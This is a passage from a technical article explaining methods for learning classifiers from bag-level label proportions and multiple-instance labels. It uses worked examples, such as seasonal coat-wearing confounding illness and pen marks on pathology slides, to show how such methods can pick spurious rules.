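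Matching the known proportion does not always increase errors so much. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, constructed a case in which the learner must set a cut-off on a score between 0 and 1. The scores of the negative class are spread evenly, the density of the positive class rises linearly from zero, and half of all instances are positive. The best cut-off is 0.5, where the two densities are equal. Matching the proportion moves the cut-off to about 0.62, so that half of all scores lie above it, but this raises the share of wrong labels only from 37.5% to 38.2%.

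For random bags there is a simple repair. Rearranging the formula for the expected error gives

$$\beta=k\,E-(k-1)(q-p)^2$$

where $E$ is the expected squared error on the share. The learner can estimate everything on the right from the bags. For the clinic's cough rule this gives $0.67-0=0.67$, and for the fever rule $11.33-11=0.33$, which are the true error rates. Li and colleagues prove that minimising this corrected quantity leads to the best rule in the family as the number of bags grows, whether or not that rule is perfect.

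In their experiments with image collections, however, ordinary proportion matching did about as well as the corrected version, though the corrected version learned faster. They suggest that the bias matters little because large neural networks can represent a nearly perfect rule. This seems plausible for clear photographs of animals or digits, but less convincing for a disease whose symptoms overlap with those of a cold.

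### Two bags give two equations

Another approach uses bags whose shares differ, and it does not need anyone to assign people to bags at random. Quadrianto and colleagues call their version the mean map. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average features of all the people in two bags, for instance the average temperature or the fraction with a cough, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the shares who are ill. If the ill have average features $a$ in both bags and the healthy have average features $b$ in both, then

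$$\mu_1=\pi_1a+(1-\pi_1)b,\qquad \mu_2=\pi_2a+(1-\pi_2)b$$

The learner knows everything except $a$ and $b$, so it can solve for them:

$$a=\frac{(1-\pi_2)\mu_1-(1-\pi_1)\mu_2}{\pi_1-\pi_2},\qquad b=\frac{\pi_1\mu_2-\pi_2\mu_1}{\pi_1-\pi_2}$$

In one week, 40% of people were ill and 40% had a fever. In the other, both figures were 50%. The equations give $a=1$ and $b=0$, which correctly implies that all the ill and none of the healthy have a fever. Assigning each person their week's rate, by contrast, could hardly distinguish the two groups.

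In logistic regression and similar models, the labels affect training only through one average, which combines features and labels. If ill counts as $+1$ and healthy as $-1$, that average is $pa-(1-p)b$, where $p$ is the share of ill people among those the learner wants to classify. The rest of the calculation depends on the unlabelled records. A learner that knows $p$ and the two averages $a$ and $b$ can therefore train almost as if it had every individual label. Quadrianto and colleagues prove that its estimate improves with more data at the same rate as it would with individual labels, up to constants.

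Those constants can be large when the shares are close together, because the solution divides by $\pi_1-\pi_2$. With shares of 60% and 20%, $a=2\mu_1-\mu_2$, so if the two averages are each off by one percentage point in opposite directions, $a$ is off by three points. With shares of 50% and 40%, $a=6\mu_1-5\mu_2$, and the same errors put $a$ off by eleven points. If the shares are equal, there is no unique solution.

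Quadrianto and colleagues tested the method on standard data sets, usually with one bag of only positive instances and another containing a mixture. On census records, the mean map misclassified 18.9% of people, compared with 24.6% when everyone received the more common label. On breast cancer data, the figures were 5.3% and 34.5%. On a three-class DNA data set, the error was 14.8% when two of the three bags each contained a single class, but 31.3% when all three were mixtures.

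Scott and Zhang removed the restriction to particular models. Their method pairs a bag with a higher share of positives with a bag with a lower share, and provisionally labels everyone in the first positive and everyone in the second negative. Many of these labels are wrong, but the known shares determine how many, so the learner can correct for them. The method weights each pair in proportion to the square of the difference between its shares, so weeks with 60% and 20% ill get 16 times the weight of equally large weeks with 50% and 40%. Scott and Zhang prove that a version of this method approaches the lowest achievable error, averaged equally over the two classes, as the number of bags grows, even if the bags are small and contain both classes.

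Random bags all have the same expected share, and the larger they are, the closer their actual shares come to it. Scott and Zhang argue that this is why so many papers report worse results for larger bags. It may explain part of the steep fall that Tsai and Lin measured on photographs. When Scott and Zhang instead drew the shares evenly between 0 and 50%, larger bags barely worsened their method's results. They divided 8,192 census records into either 1,024 bags of 8 people or 16 bags of 512. With the larger bags, their method's probability of ranking a random positive instance above a random negative one fell only from 0.873 to 0.867, while an older method's fell from 0.872 to 0.726.

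All these results assume that, among people with the same label, features don't depend on the bag, a condition Quadrianto and colleagues call crucial. Ill people must have the same distribution of features in every bag, and so must healthy people. Both teams built their bags from labelled data in a way that made this true, but a health office has no such control. The weeks whose shares of illness differ most are the most useful for the equations, but they are also likely to differ most in temperature, clothing and everything else that changes with the season.

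### Coats in winter

Suppose the office has one bag from winter and one of the same size from summer, and each record shows only whether the person wore a coat. In winter 60% of people are ill and 60% wear coats. In summer both figures are 20%. Illness and coat-wearing are independent within each season, so people in coats are no more likely to be ill than people without coats in the same season.

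Let $a$ be the fraction of ill people who wear coats and $b$ the fraction of healthy people who do. The mean-map equations are

$$0.6a+0.4b=0.6,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b=0.2$$

and their only solution is $a=1$, $b=0$. According to the equations, all the ill and none of the healthy wear coats. In fact 60% of both groups wear them in winter and 20% of both in summer. The season changes how healthy and ill people dress, and the equations attribute the whole change to illness. It is Robinson's problem with seasons instead of states, since the association exists only between the groups.

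The rule "coat means ill" predicts that 60% of people are ill in winter and 20% in summer, which matches both totals. In winter, it is right for the 36% of people who are ill and wear a coat and the 16% who are well and don't. In summer, the corresponding groups are 4% and 64%. The table compares this rule with two that ignore coats. The error on totals is the sum of the squared errors for the two seasons.

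| Rule | Error on totals | Right in winter | Right in summer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat means ill | 0 | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone is healthy | 0.40 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone is ill in winter, healthy in summer | 0.20 | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The coat rule is no better for individuals than labelling everyone healthy, but it scores perfectly on the training criterion. The most accurate of the three rules scores worse because it overestimates illness in winter and underestimates it in summer. The trivial solution, which gives everyone a probability of 0.6 in winter and 0.2 in summer, also matches both totals. It is preferable to the coat rule here because it doesn't give a false impression of distinguishing between people, and choosing the more likely label for each person would be right 70% of the time.

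With two bags and two unknowns, the equations nearly always have an exact solution, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the condition holds. A third bag provides a check, but an ordinary one may not help. A spring with 40% ill and 40% in coats would fit the wrong solution exactly. The office needs a bag in which the two percentages differ, such as a summer outbreak with 60% ill and 20% in coats. The coat rule then predicts that 20% are ill, which is 40 points too low, and it is right about only 44% of people. The outbreak also contradicts the winter equation, because the same expression, $0.6a+0.4b$, now has to equal 0.2.

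Adding the outbreak to the training data would reveal the problem but not fix it. The least-squares fit to all three bags gives $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, so coats still appear to be six times as common among the ill. An office that looked only at these values would miss the sign of trouble, which is that the equations are 20 points off for both the winter and the outbreak.

Even an ordinary winter provides some evidence against the coat rule if the office has data from many separate weeks, because illness and coats fluctuate independently from week to week within a season. In a town of 1,000 people, the share wearing coats would typically differ from the share who are ill by about 2 percentage points. In a city of a million, the gap would be about 0.07 points, too small to notice in rounded figures. Larger bags therefore hide the small fluctuations that count against the wrong rule, but not the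 large swings between seasons that support it.

The practical effect depends on how far real groups depart from the condition. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using 123 yes-or-no attributes and only the share of high earners in each group. They grouped people by existing categories instead of at random. For comparison, they gave each person the more common label in their group.

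| Groups | Number of bags | Error of the learned rule | Error of the group's more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| Education | 16 | 19.6% | 22.3% |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Relationship in the household | 5 | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Race | 5 | 24.0% | 24.3% |

People in different occupations surely differ in more than income, yet the learned rule was clearly better than the comparison for four of the five groupings, even with only five bags. Violating the condition is therefore not always as damaging as in the coat example, where the only available feature was the misleading one. Here, some of the 123 attributes probably have a similar relation to income in every group. The exception was grouping by race, which gave almost no improvement. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the five groups being so similar that most of the bags were redundant.

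## Extra assumptions that choose among solutions with the right proportions

A learner needs a prior to choose between rules that match the same totals. Researchers have tried a preference for a wide gap between the classes, a preference for giving similar records the same label, rough knowledge about groups, and the assumption that records were assigned to bags at random. All four have produced accurate classifiers on some standard data sets, but each can lead the learner to choose a wrong rule over the right one.

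### A wide margin between the classes

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary, and places it so that the gap between the boundary and the nearest instances, called the margin, is as wide as possible. Ordinarily it needs individual labels. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions*, treated the missing labels as unknowns and searched for the labels and the boundary together. Their proportion-SVM minimises

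$$\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_is_i)+C_p\sum_k|\hat p_k-p_k|$$

Here $s_i=w\cdot x_i+b$ is the score of instance $i$, $y_i$ is its guessed label ($+1$ or $-1$), and $\hat p_k$ is the share of positive guesses in bag $k$. The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second penalises instances that lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the third penalises differences between $\hat p_k$ and the reported share for each bag.

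Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so the program alternates between two easier steps. It starts with random labels and fits an ordinary SVM to them. Then it relabels each bag to suit the new boundary. For example, if it keeps to a share of 30 ill people in 100, it labels the 30 with the highest scores as ill. It repeats both steps until the total stops falling. Because this process can end in a poor solution, Yu, Liu and colleagues ran the program from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest total.

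The mean map assumes that instances with the same label look alike across bags, but proportion-SVM does not. In a small artificial example with two bags, the average of the bag with 60% positives fell on the negative side of the true boundary, and the average of the bag with 40% positives fell on the positive side. The mean map and an older SVM method that treats each bag's average as a single instance both labelled every instance wrongly. Proportion-SVM labelled them all correctly because the two classes formed clearly separate groups.

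The margin also helped on real data with random bags. On one DNA classification task, proportion-SVM's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 92.5% as bags grew from 2 to 64 instances, while the mean map's fell from 92.1% to 72.6%. Proportion-SVM also worked when every bag had the same share of positives, which leaves the mean map without a unique solution. On a collection of voting records with 38.6% positives in every bag, it classified 94.2% of instances correctly with bags of 8 and 86.7% with bags of 32. If every bag were exactly half positive, however, the margin could not distinguish a rule from its complete reversal, since both have the same boundary.

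Ma, Li and colleagues train neural networks in a similar way in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026). An algorithm finds definite labels that satisfy each bag's proportions, and the network learns from those labels and also matches the proportions directly.

However, a wide gap may separate the wrong groups. Without any proportions, proportion-SVM divides the data where the gap is widest. Suppose the health office adds body temperature to the records of the coat example, where the share of people who are ill equals the share who wear coats in each season. Temperature separates ill people from healthy people perfectly, but the gap is narrow, with the closest people 0.2 units from the boundary. The office codes coats as $+1$ and no coats as $-1$. A rule based on temperature and a rule based on coats both match every total. To separate the classes without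 error, the temperature rule needs a weight of 5, which makes the first term 12.5. The coat rule needs a weight of only 1, which makes the term 0.5, so the learner selects the coat rule.

The choice also depends on the units. If the office multiplied every temperature by ten, the temperature rule would need a weight of 0.5 and would be chosen. Yu, Liu and colleagues scaled every attribute to run from −1 to 1, a sensible way to avoid arbitrary units. But this scaling gives any yes-or-no attribute, including coats, the widest possible gap.

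### Similar records, similar labels

Another common assumption is that people with similar records usually have the same label. Havaldar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Label Proportions: Bootstrapping Supervised Learners via Belief Propagation*, borrowed a technique from error-correcting codes. A receiver of a damaged message can recover its bits by using known checks on groups of them. Havaldar and colleagues treated the labels as the bits and the bag counts as the checks, and added a further check for each pair of similar records. They assigned every possible labelling a probability

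$$P(y)\propto\exp\Big(-\lambda_b\sum_S\Big(\sum_{j\in S}y_j-n_S\Big)^2-\lambda_s\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2\Big)$$

where each $y_i$ is 0 or 1, $n_S$ is the number of positives reported for bag $S$, and $k_{ij}$ measures the similarity of neighbouring records $i$ and $j$. The constants $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of the two kinds of check. A labelling is less probable if it misses the counts or gives neighbours different labels.

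There are too many labellings to list, so an algorithm called belief propagation estimates each instance's probability of being positive by repeatedly passing estimates between linked instances. The program turns these probabilities into provisional labels and trains a neural network on both the labels and the bag shares. It then uses the network's new numerical representation of each instance to look for better neighbours and runs the procedure again. One or two rounds were usually enough.

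Havaldar and colleagues tested the method on random bags and measured the probability that it ranked a random positive instance above a random negative one. On records of a bank's marketing campaign, this probability was 81.0% with bags of 2,048, compared with 65.6% for the nearest competing method and 86.6% for a network trained on individual labels. When they kept only a tenth of the links between similar records, the probability fell by around 18% on this data set, so similarity contributed much of the method's performance.

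The results on photographs were mixed. With bags of 2,048, the method reached 71.2% at telling ships from everything else, compared with 63.8% for the best competitor. At telling animals from machines, the method reached 70.1%, and an older method reached 75.2%.

Similarity misleads the learner if the most obvious groups in the data are not the ones the office cares about. For example, children's records might differ greatly from adults', while ill and healthy children have almost identical records. If the share of children in each bag equals the share who are ill, the labelling "children are ill" matches every count without separating any neighbours. Suppose the correct labelling also matches every count but separates 20 pairs of neighbours, each of which lowers the exponent by 0.5. The formula then makes the correct labelling $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less probable than the wrong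 one.

Newer methods learn which pictures are similar before they use the proportions. In contrastive learning, a network typically learns to assign similar lists of numbers to two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and dissimilar lists to different pictures. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Label Proportions Learning*, first train a network this way without labels, then use the bag proportions to train a classifier on top of it. In a second stage, they refine the resulting provisional labels, divide them into more and less reliable sets, and train the final classifier on both. They report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods.

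The choice of alterations is part of the prior in this approach. A network that learns to ignore changes of colour will do poorly on a task where only colour matters, and the proportions may not be informative enough to correct it. It is also harder to tell which alterations preserve the meaning of tables of data, such as the health office's records. *Class-aware and Augmentation-free Contrastive Learning from Label Proportion* (2024) avoids alterations for this reason and learns from the differences between the bags' proportions instead. This could make it more sensitive to anything else that differs between the bags.

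Networks trained on captioned pictures provide a richer measure of similarity. The workshop paper *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions in the Era of Large-Scale Vision-Language Models* reports that lightly adjusting CLIP, one such network, gave much better results than methods designed for proportions. This is plausible for photographs, because captions often name the things the learner has to recognise. However, the gain comes from the captions, which are another kind of label, and a health office may have no equivalent for its patient records.

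### Rough bounds and comparisons between groups

Experts often know roughly how groups differ without knowing exact proportions. Hope and Shahaf (2016), in *Ballpark Learning*, adapted the large-margin approach to this kind of knowledge. Their program alternates between guessing labels and fitting an SVM, but the guessed shares only have to satisfy conditions such as

$$l_k\le\hat p_k\le u_k,\qquad l_{12}\le\hat p_1-\hat p_2\le u_{12}$$

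The first condition bounds the share of positives in one bag, and the second bounds the difference in that share between two bags. Bags may overlap, and they need not include every instance.

In one experiment, Hope and Shahaf classified film reviews as positive or negative. They formed three bags from reviews containing the words "great", "good" and "bad", of which about 60%, 45% and 25% were positive. Instead of these figures, the program had a lower bound of half the true share for each bag, an upper bound for "great", and the order of the bags by share of positive reviews. It classified 71% of reviews correctly, as many as an SVM trained on 100 individually labelled reviews. A simpler method, trained with all the "great" and "good" reviews labelled positive and all the "bad" ones negative, classified 52% correctly. Removing the chosen words from the reviews lowered the program's accuracy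 by less than one percentage point, so it had learned to use other words too.

Hope and Shahaf also predicted which people in a US census sample earned more than $50,000, using rough bounds for groups with different levels of education. Their accuracy of 74% to 77% matched that of an SVM trained on up to 900 individual labels. But only about a quarter of the people in these groups were high earners, so labelling everyone a low earner would be right about 75% of the time. The film reviews are much better evidence for the method because half of them were positive.

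Loose bounds can be enough if they exclude trivial solutions. On messages from internet discussion groups, accuracy stayed fairly stable as Hope and Shahaf loosened the upper bound on the proportion of positives in the bags with the most positives. It collapsed when the bound reached 100%, at which point labelling every message positive satisfied all the constraints.

Comparisons between groups can also select the wrong property. Hope and Shahaf used a list of states by religiosity to rank Alabama above Florida and Florida above New York, then looked for words in tweets that produced this order. The words at the religious end included "pray" and "easter", but also "road", "trip" and "drove". Hope and Shahaf acknowledge that the program may have found social differences other than religion. Three states can be ordered in six ways, so a word whose frequency is unrelated to religion and varies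 arbitrarily between states has a one in six chance of producing the right order. Among 6,000 such words, about 1,000 would do so.

If the health office replaced the exact weekly shares with correct bounds, wrong rules would only pass more easily. Expert knowledge can exclude the coat rule if it concerns groups other than the weekly ones, such as people with and without a fever in the same winter. A doctor might be confident that illness is at least 30 percentage points more common among people with a fever. If equal shares of both groups wear coats, the coat rule predicts no difference between them and violates the doctor's constraint. The office would not need to test anyone, but it would have to know beforehand that fever is informative.

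### A corrected label for random bags

For random bags, Li and colleagues' correction recovers a rule's error on individuals from its error on shares. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, correct the labels instead, with a method called EasyLLP. Take a person with record $x$ in a random bag of $k$ people, and let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that someone with this record is ill. If a share $a$ of the bag is ill, the number of ill people is $ka$. The other $k-1$ people are a random sample, so each of them is ill with probability $p$, the rate in the whole population, whatever the first person's record shows. On average, therefore,

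$$E[ka\mid x]=\eta(x)+(k-1)p$$

Subtracting $(k-1)p$ from both sides gives

$$E[k(a-p)+p\mid x]=\eta(x)$$

The learner can estimate the population rate $p$ by averaging all the reported shares. It then gives everyone in a bag of size $k$ with reported share $a$ the corrected label $k(a-p)+p$. In a bag of 10 with 60% ill, when the population rate is 40%, the corrected label is $10\times0.2+0.4=2.4$.

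A corrected label of 240% can't be a person's probability of being ill. The corrected label is right only on average, over many bags containing people with the same record. If one person in a bag of 10 is certainly ill, the bag has an average of $1+9\times0.4=4.6$ ill people, and the average corrected label is 1. If that person is certainly healthy, these averages are 3.6 and 0.

In a bag of 10, each person changes the count by at most one, while chance variation among the other nine typically changes it by about $\sqrt{9\times0.4\times0.6}$, or 1.5. In a bag of 1,000, the others change it by about 15.5, so one person's illness is very hard to detect. The variance of the corrected label grows in proportion to the bag size $k$, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues calculate that the learner needs roughly $k$ times as much data as with individual labels. The noise is smaller when illness is very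 rare or very common, because the counts then vary less.

Training works with almost any measure of error. If $\ell_1$ is the penalty for a prediction when the person is ill and $\ell_0$ the penalty when the person is healthy, the learner uses

$$\tilde y\,\ell_1+(1-\tilde y)\,\ell_0,\qquad \tilde y=k(a-p)+p$$

For the bag above, this is $2.4\,\ell_1-1.4\,\ell_0$. Because $\ell_0$ has a negative weight, a flexible neural network can push the training criterion far below zero by predicting illness with near certainty for everyone in that bag, which makes $\ell_0$ very large. This does not improve its predictions for new cases.

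Proportion matching avoids this problem, and it is also justified for random bags if the family of rules contains the true probabilities $\eta(x)$. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that these probabilities are then the only solution that minimises the expected squared error on the shares. Otherwise, proportion matching can fail badly. In an example with 100,000 instances in bags of 500, its error on the training shares kept falling while its error on new individuals rose. EasyLLP's error estimate followed the individual error much more closely.

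Their other experiments show the same trade-off. Proportion matching did better with a large image network, but when the model was too simple or the labels were noisy, EasyLLP lost accuracy more slowly as bags grew.

In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) present a later method and report that the amount of data it needs depends less on bag size than in earlier results. They set some bags aside to estimate the population rate and the rule's average prediction. In the remaining bags, they subtract these averages from the reported counts and the predictions before comparing the two, and they ignore extreme gaps. The method still relies on random bags.

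### What goes wrong with weeks and seasons

EasyLLP's derivation treats everyone else in the bag as a random sample of the whole population. In a winter bag, the others are ill at the winter rate. If $p_w$ is the rate in the person's own week, the average corrected label becomes

$$\eta(x)+(k-1)\big(E[p_w\mid x]-p\big)$$

where $E[p_w\mid x]$ is the average weekly rate that people with this record experience. The extra term disappears only if the record gives no hint of how common illness was that week, but a coat is such a hint.

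In the coat example, three quarters of all coats appear in winter, when 60% of people are ill, and the rest in summer, when 20% are. The average illness rate around a person in a coat is 50%, compared with 40% in the population. Over both seasons, the true probability that someone in a coat is ill is also 50%. With bags of 10, however, the average corrected label for someone in a coat is $0.5+9\times0.1=1.4$. For someone without a coat it is −0.27, although the true probability is 33%. With bags of 1,000, the average for people in coats is about 100.

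More data would reduce the noise around these averages but would not change them. The correction multiplies every departure from the population rate by the size of the bag. This is appropriate if the departure happened by chance, but it leads to large errors if winter caused it.

Before using the correction, the office can check whether chance could explain its shares. If bags of 1,000 are drawn at random from a population with a 40% rate, their shares should typically differ from 40% by about 1.5 percentage points. Shares of 60% and 20% each differ by 20 points, far more than is typical for random bags.

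The office could instead apply the correction separately within each season, using the season's own rate as $p$. If each winter bag were a random sample of the winter's residents, the average corrected label would be 0.6 with or without a coat, which is correct. But if illness also rises and falls within the winter, the same problem recurs on that smaller scale. With a separate rate for every bag, $a-p$ is always zero and everyone gets the bag's own share, which is the trivial solution again.

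### Accuracy in larger and less random bags

Yu, Liu and colleagues, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, and Havaldar and colleagues all used random bags for their main accuracy comparisons. In *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on both random and non-random bags. They made the non-random bags by sorting the images into clusters and drawing each bag from these clusters. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly in CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection that Tsai and Lin also used.

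| Method | Random bags of 4 | Random bags of 128 | Clustered bags of 4 | Clustered bags of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching | 82.0 | 49.2 | 81.3 | 58.7 |
| EasyLLP | 66.9 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 16.5 |
| Proportional value classification | 84.3 | 76.0 | 84.6 | 78.4 |

EasyLLP did much worse with clustered bags, as its derivation suggests. On clothing pictures and handwritten Japanese characters, its accuracy with clustered bags of 128 was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The negative penalties probably caused part of its weakness even on random bags. A variant that stops the training error from falling too far reached 47.5% on random CIFAR-10 bags of 128.

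Proportion matching, by contrast, was more accurate with clustered bags of 128 than with random ones, reaching 72.5% rather than 28.3% on the Japanese characters. This fits Scott and Zhang's explanation of why large random bags are uninformative, since clustering gives bags with more varied proportions. In a third set of bags, each bag's proportions were drawn at random and the bag was then filled with images to match. With bags of 128 made this way, proportion matching reached 54.7% on CIFAR-10.

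Proportional value classification, the new method in the table, keeps most of its accuracy by treating each possible count as a separate answer. It calculates the probability of the reported count from the network's individual probabilities. If one person in a bag of two is ill, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 get a perfect score from proportion matching because their average is right. But they make a count of one only 50% likely, while probabilities of 1 and 0 make it certain. With 50 ill people in a bag of 100, giving everyone 0.5 makes the exact count only 8% likely, so the method discourages this trivial solution.

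However, probabilities of 0 and 1 make the count just as certain, so the method does not determine which of the two people is ill. The network has to learn that from patterns across bags. If the number of coats in every bag equalled the number of ill people, the coat rule would score perfectly, and predicting 60% for everyone in winter would score worse, even though it better reflects the uncertainty.

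Clustered images are also an easier test than seasons because a picture of a cat shows a cat whichever bag it is in, whereas the chance that someone in a coat is ill depends on the season. The theory behind proportional value classification assumes that a label depends only on the instance's own features. Ma and colleagues also assume this in their paper on moment matching, although they let the features influence how bags form. If the office added the date to each record, the assumption would hold in the coat example, but the best possible rule would then be to give everyone the season's rate.

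Recent work suggests that large bags may become less of an obstacle. *Forming Auxiliary High-confident Instance-level Loss to Promote Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) reports that its method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.08% as bags grew from 16 to 256, while that of other methods fell by over 40%. The method gives more weight to provisional labels in which the network is confident. In a seasonal data set, however, the network could be confident in labels it had based on a spurious feature such as coats, and the weighting would then reinforce the error.

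None of these accuracy comparisons forms bags by week or season. Hope and Shahaf grouped tweets by state, but only to explore differences in language, and they had no individual labels to measure accuracy against. The figures for random and clustered images are therefore poor guides to the accuracy the health office could expect.

### Choosing a model without individual labels

Every method here has settings, such as the strength of the margin or of the links between similar records. The office has no individual labels to compare predictions with, so it needs another way to choose these settings. Yu, Liu and colleagues chose the ones that gave the smallest total error on the shares of held-out bags. Hope and Shahaf had only bounds, so they split every bag, trained on one part, and measured how far the predictions for the other part violated the bounds.

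Both procedures suit random splits, but neither can detect a rule that uses the season. If the office splits each week's records in half, the held-out half has the same weather and roughly the same share of coats. As with the fuel forecast, the office would need to hold out a period when illness and cold weather do not coincide.

EasyLLP can also be used to choose a rule, by estimating each finished rule's error on individuals from held-out totals. With random bags, the estimate is correct on average. With the seasonal bags of 10 in the coat example, the coat rule's estimated error would be −32%, although its true error is 40%, and an office that chose the lowest estimate would choose the coat rule. A negative error rate that persists over many bags is an obvious warning, but with a milder seasonal effect the estimate could be wrong and still look reasonable.

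Published comparisons often avoid the problem. Havaldar and colleagues tuned their method and its competitors on held-out individual labels, as part of a search over many settings. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reported each method's highest accuracy across seven learning rates, and noted that one competing method had another setting that was hard to choose without individual labels. These practices let researchers compare methods at their best, but someone who has only totals may get less accurate results.

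A few individual labels would help a lot. If the office tested 30 randomly chosen residents spread over both seasons, the coat rule would classify roughly 18 of them correctly, while a rule with 95% accuracy would classify 28 or 29 correctly. Proportion-SVM and Ballpark Learning can also train on such labels alongside the totals or bounds. Hope and Shahaf's preliminary experiments suggest that this improves accuracy, though they did not study how many labels are needed.

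## Neural networks that learn from what is absent in a labelled group

In multiple-instance learning, the learner knows whether a bag contains any positive instances but, unlike with a label proportion, not how many. Many pathology labels are like this because a doctor looking for cancer often gives one verdict on a whole slide of tissue. A scanned slide has millions of pixels, so programs cut it into small patches, often thousands of them, and treat the slide as a bag and the patches as its instances. Labelling the patches takes a lot of expert time. Obeid, Boumaraf and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Histopathology with Deep Learning Under Data Scarcity*, cite estimates of about 900 hours for 912 slides and 120 to 230 hours for 50 images of 12 million pixels each.

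The standard rule, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states it, is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive:

$$Y=\max(y_1,\dots,y_m)$$

A negative label gives much more information about the individual members of a group than a positive one. If a slide of 10,000 patches is healthy, every patch is healthy. If the slide shows cancer, at least one patch is cancerous, but the label doesn't identify which. A slide with even a small tumour is positive, however much healthy tissue surrounds it.

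Unlike in an ordinary two-class problem, the names of the classes here are not interchangeable. Almost all slides with cancer also contain healthy patches, so a program that called a slide healthy as soon as it found one healthy patch would miss nearly every cancer.

### Two ways to score a slide

Suppose a technician puts a pen mark on every healthy slide in the training set and on no others. This is the reverse of the skin-cancer photographs, where surgical ink marked the positive cases. All the slides contain ordinary tissue, but the healthy ones also have a pen mark and the cancer ones also have a tumour.

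One kind of network scores each patch, uses the highest score as the slide's score, and classifies the slide as positive if that score is above zero. To classify the healthy slides correctly, this network must score both ordinary tissue and pen marks below zero. It can then classify a cancer slide correctly only by scoring at least one tumour patch above zero, so only the right solution fits the training data.

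Another kind of network first pools the patches, summarising their features in one list of numbers for the whole slide. A final layer combines these numbers using whatever weights reduce the training error. Let $M$ be 1 if any patch has a pen mark and 0 otherwise. The final layer can compute the score $0.5-M$, which is positive when no patch has a mark. The table compares this network with one that scores each tumour patch 0.5 and every other patch −0.5, then takes the maximum over patches.

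| Patches on the slide | True label | Maximum patch score | Free final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary, pen mark (training) | Healthy | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary, ordinary, tumour (training) | Cancer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, tumour, pen mark (new) | Cancer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary, ordinary, ordinary (new) | Healthy | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both networks classify every training slide correctly, but the second misclassifies both new slides. With the maximum, an extra patch can raise a slide's score but never lower it, whereas with the free final layer, a single pen mark cancels the tumour's contribution to the score.

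The second network could have satisfied the training criterion equally well by learning to look for tumours, but a pen mark is probably much easier to recognise. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks often rely on simple features even when more structured ones are available.

### Raff and Holt's tests

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial data sets to test which networks learn from what is absent in a labelled group. They call these data sets algorithmic unit tests, after the short programs software engineers use to check one property of their code.

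Each instance in the tests is a list of 16 numbers. In the first test, every bag contains background instances, whose numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. A positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, whose numbers have either mean 0 and variance 3 or mean 1 and variance 1. The network has to learn to find these because their values overlap with those of the background instances.

Every negative training bag also contains one instance whose numbers are all close to −10, and no positive training bag does. This instance corresponds to the pen mark. It is very easy to detect, but under the multiple-instance rule a model may not treat its absence as a sign that the bag is positive. In the test data, Raff and Holt added it to every positive bag and removed it from the negative ones. They left the positive instances unchanged, so the swap does not affect a model that follows the rule.

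The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive bag a higher score than a random negative one. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data. The second condition is strict, because a model that had learned nothing useful would still get about 0.5. To score lower, it must have learned something that ranks bags the wrong way once the easy signal switches to the other class.

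Raff and Holt trained each network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. Five of the designs were in wide use, and many later models build on them. The other two, mi-Net and CausalMIL, were less popular. (The names mi-Net and MI-Net differ only in their capitals, but the networks work differently.)

| Model | How it scores a bag | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Maximum of the instance scores | 0.998 | 1.000 |
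| CausalMIL | Infers a label for each instance, then uses the highest | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Pools features, then a free final layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weighted average of features, then a free final layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | A transformer relates the instances, then a free final layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | A graph links the instances, then a free final layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
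| Hopfield network | Retrieves stored patterns, then a free final layer | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Four of the popular designs labelled nearly all training bags correctly but nearly all test bags incorrectly. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as the fifth failure, but it doesn't meet their criterion because its training AUC was no better than guessing. It had trouble learning anything in these tests, even when they varied its size.

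The other two tests use a stricter rule, under which a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance. In the second test, one kind has values near 2 and the other has values near 3. Every negative bag contains one instance of one kind, and every positive bag contains one to four of each. The easy signal near −10 is the same as before. TransMIL relied on it again and had a test AUC of 0.000. Attention pooling reached 1.000, so a network that can use absence does not always do so. The relevant instances formed tight clusters, which may have been almost as easy to find as the signal near −10.

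In the third test, which has no forbidden instance, negative training bags contain one or two instances of a single kind, and positive ones contain one or two of each kind. Positive bags therefore tend to hold more of these instances in total, so a network can do fairly well by counting them without telling the kinds apart. In the test data, Raff and Holt put 35 to 40 instances of one kind in each negative bag. AUC fell to 0.000 for GNN-MIL and 0.477 for attention pooling, while MI-Net and TransMIL both scored 1.000.

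### What a pass or a failure proves

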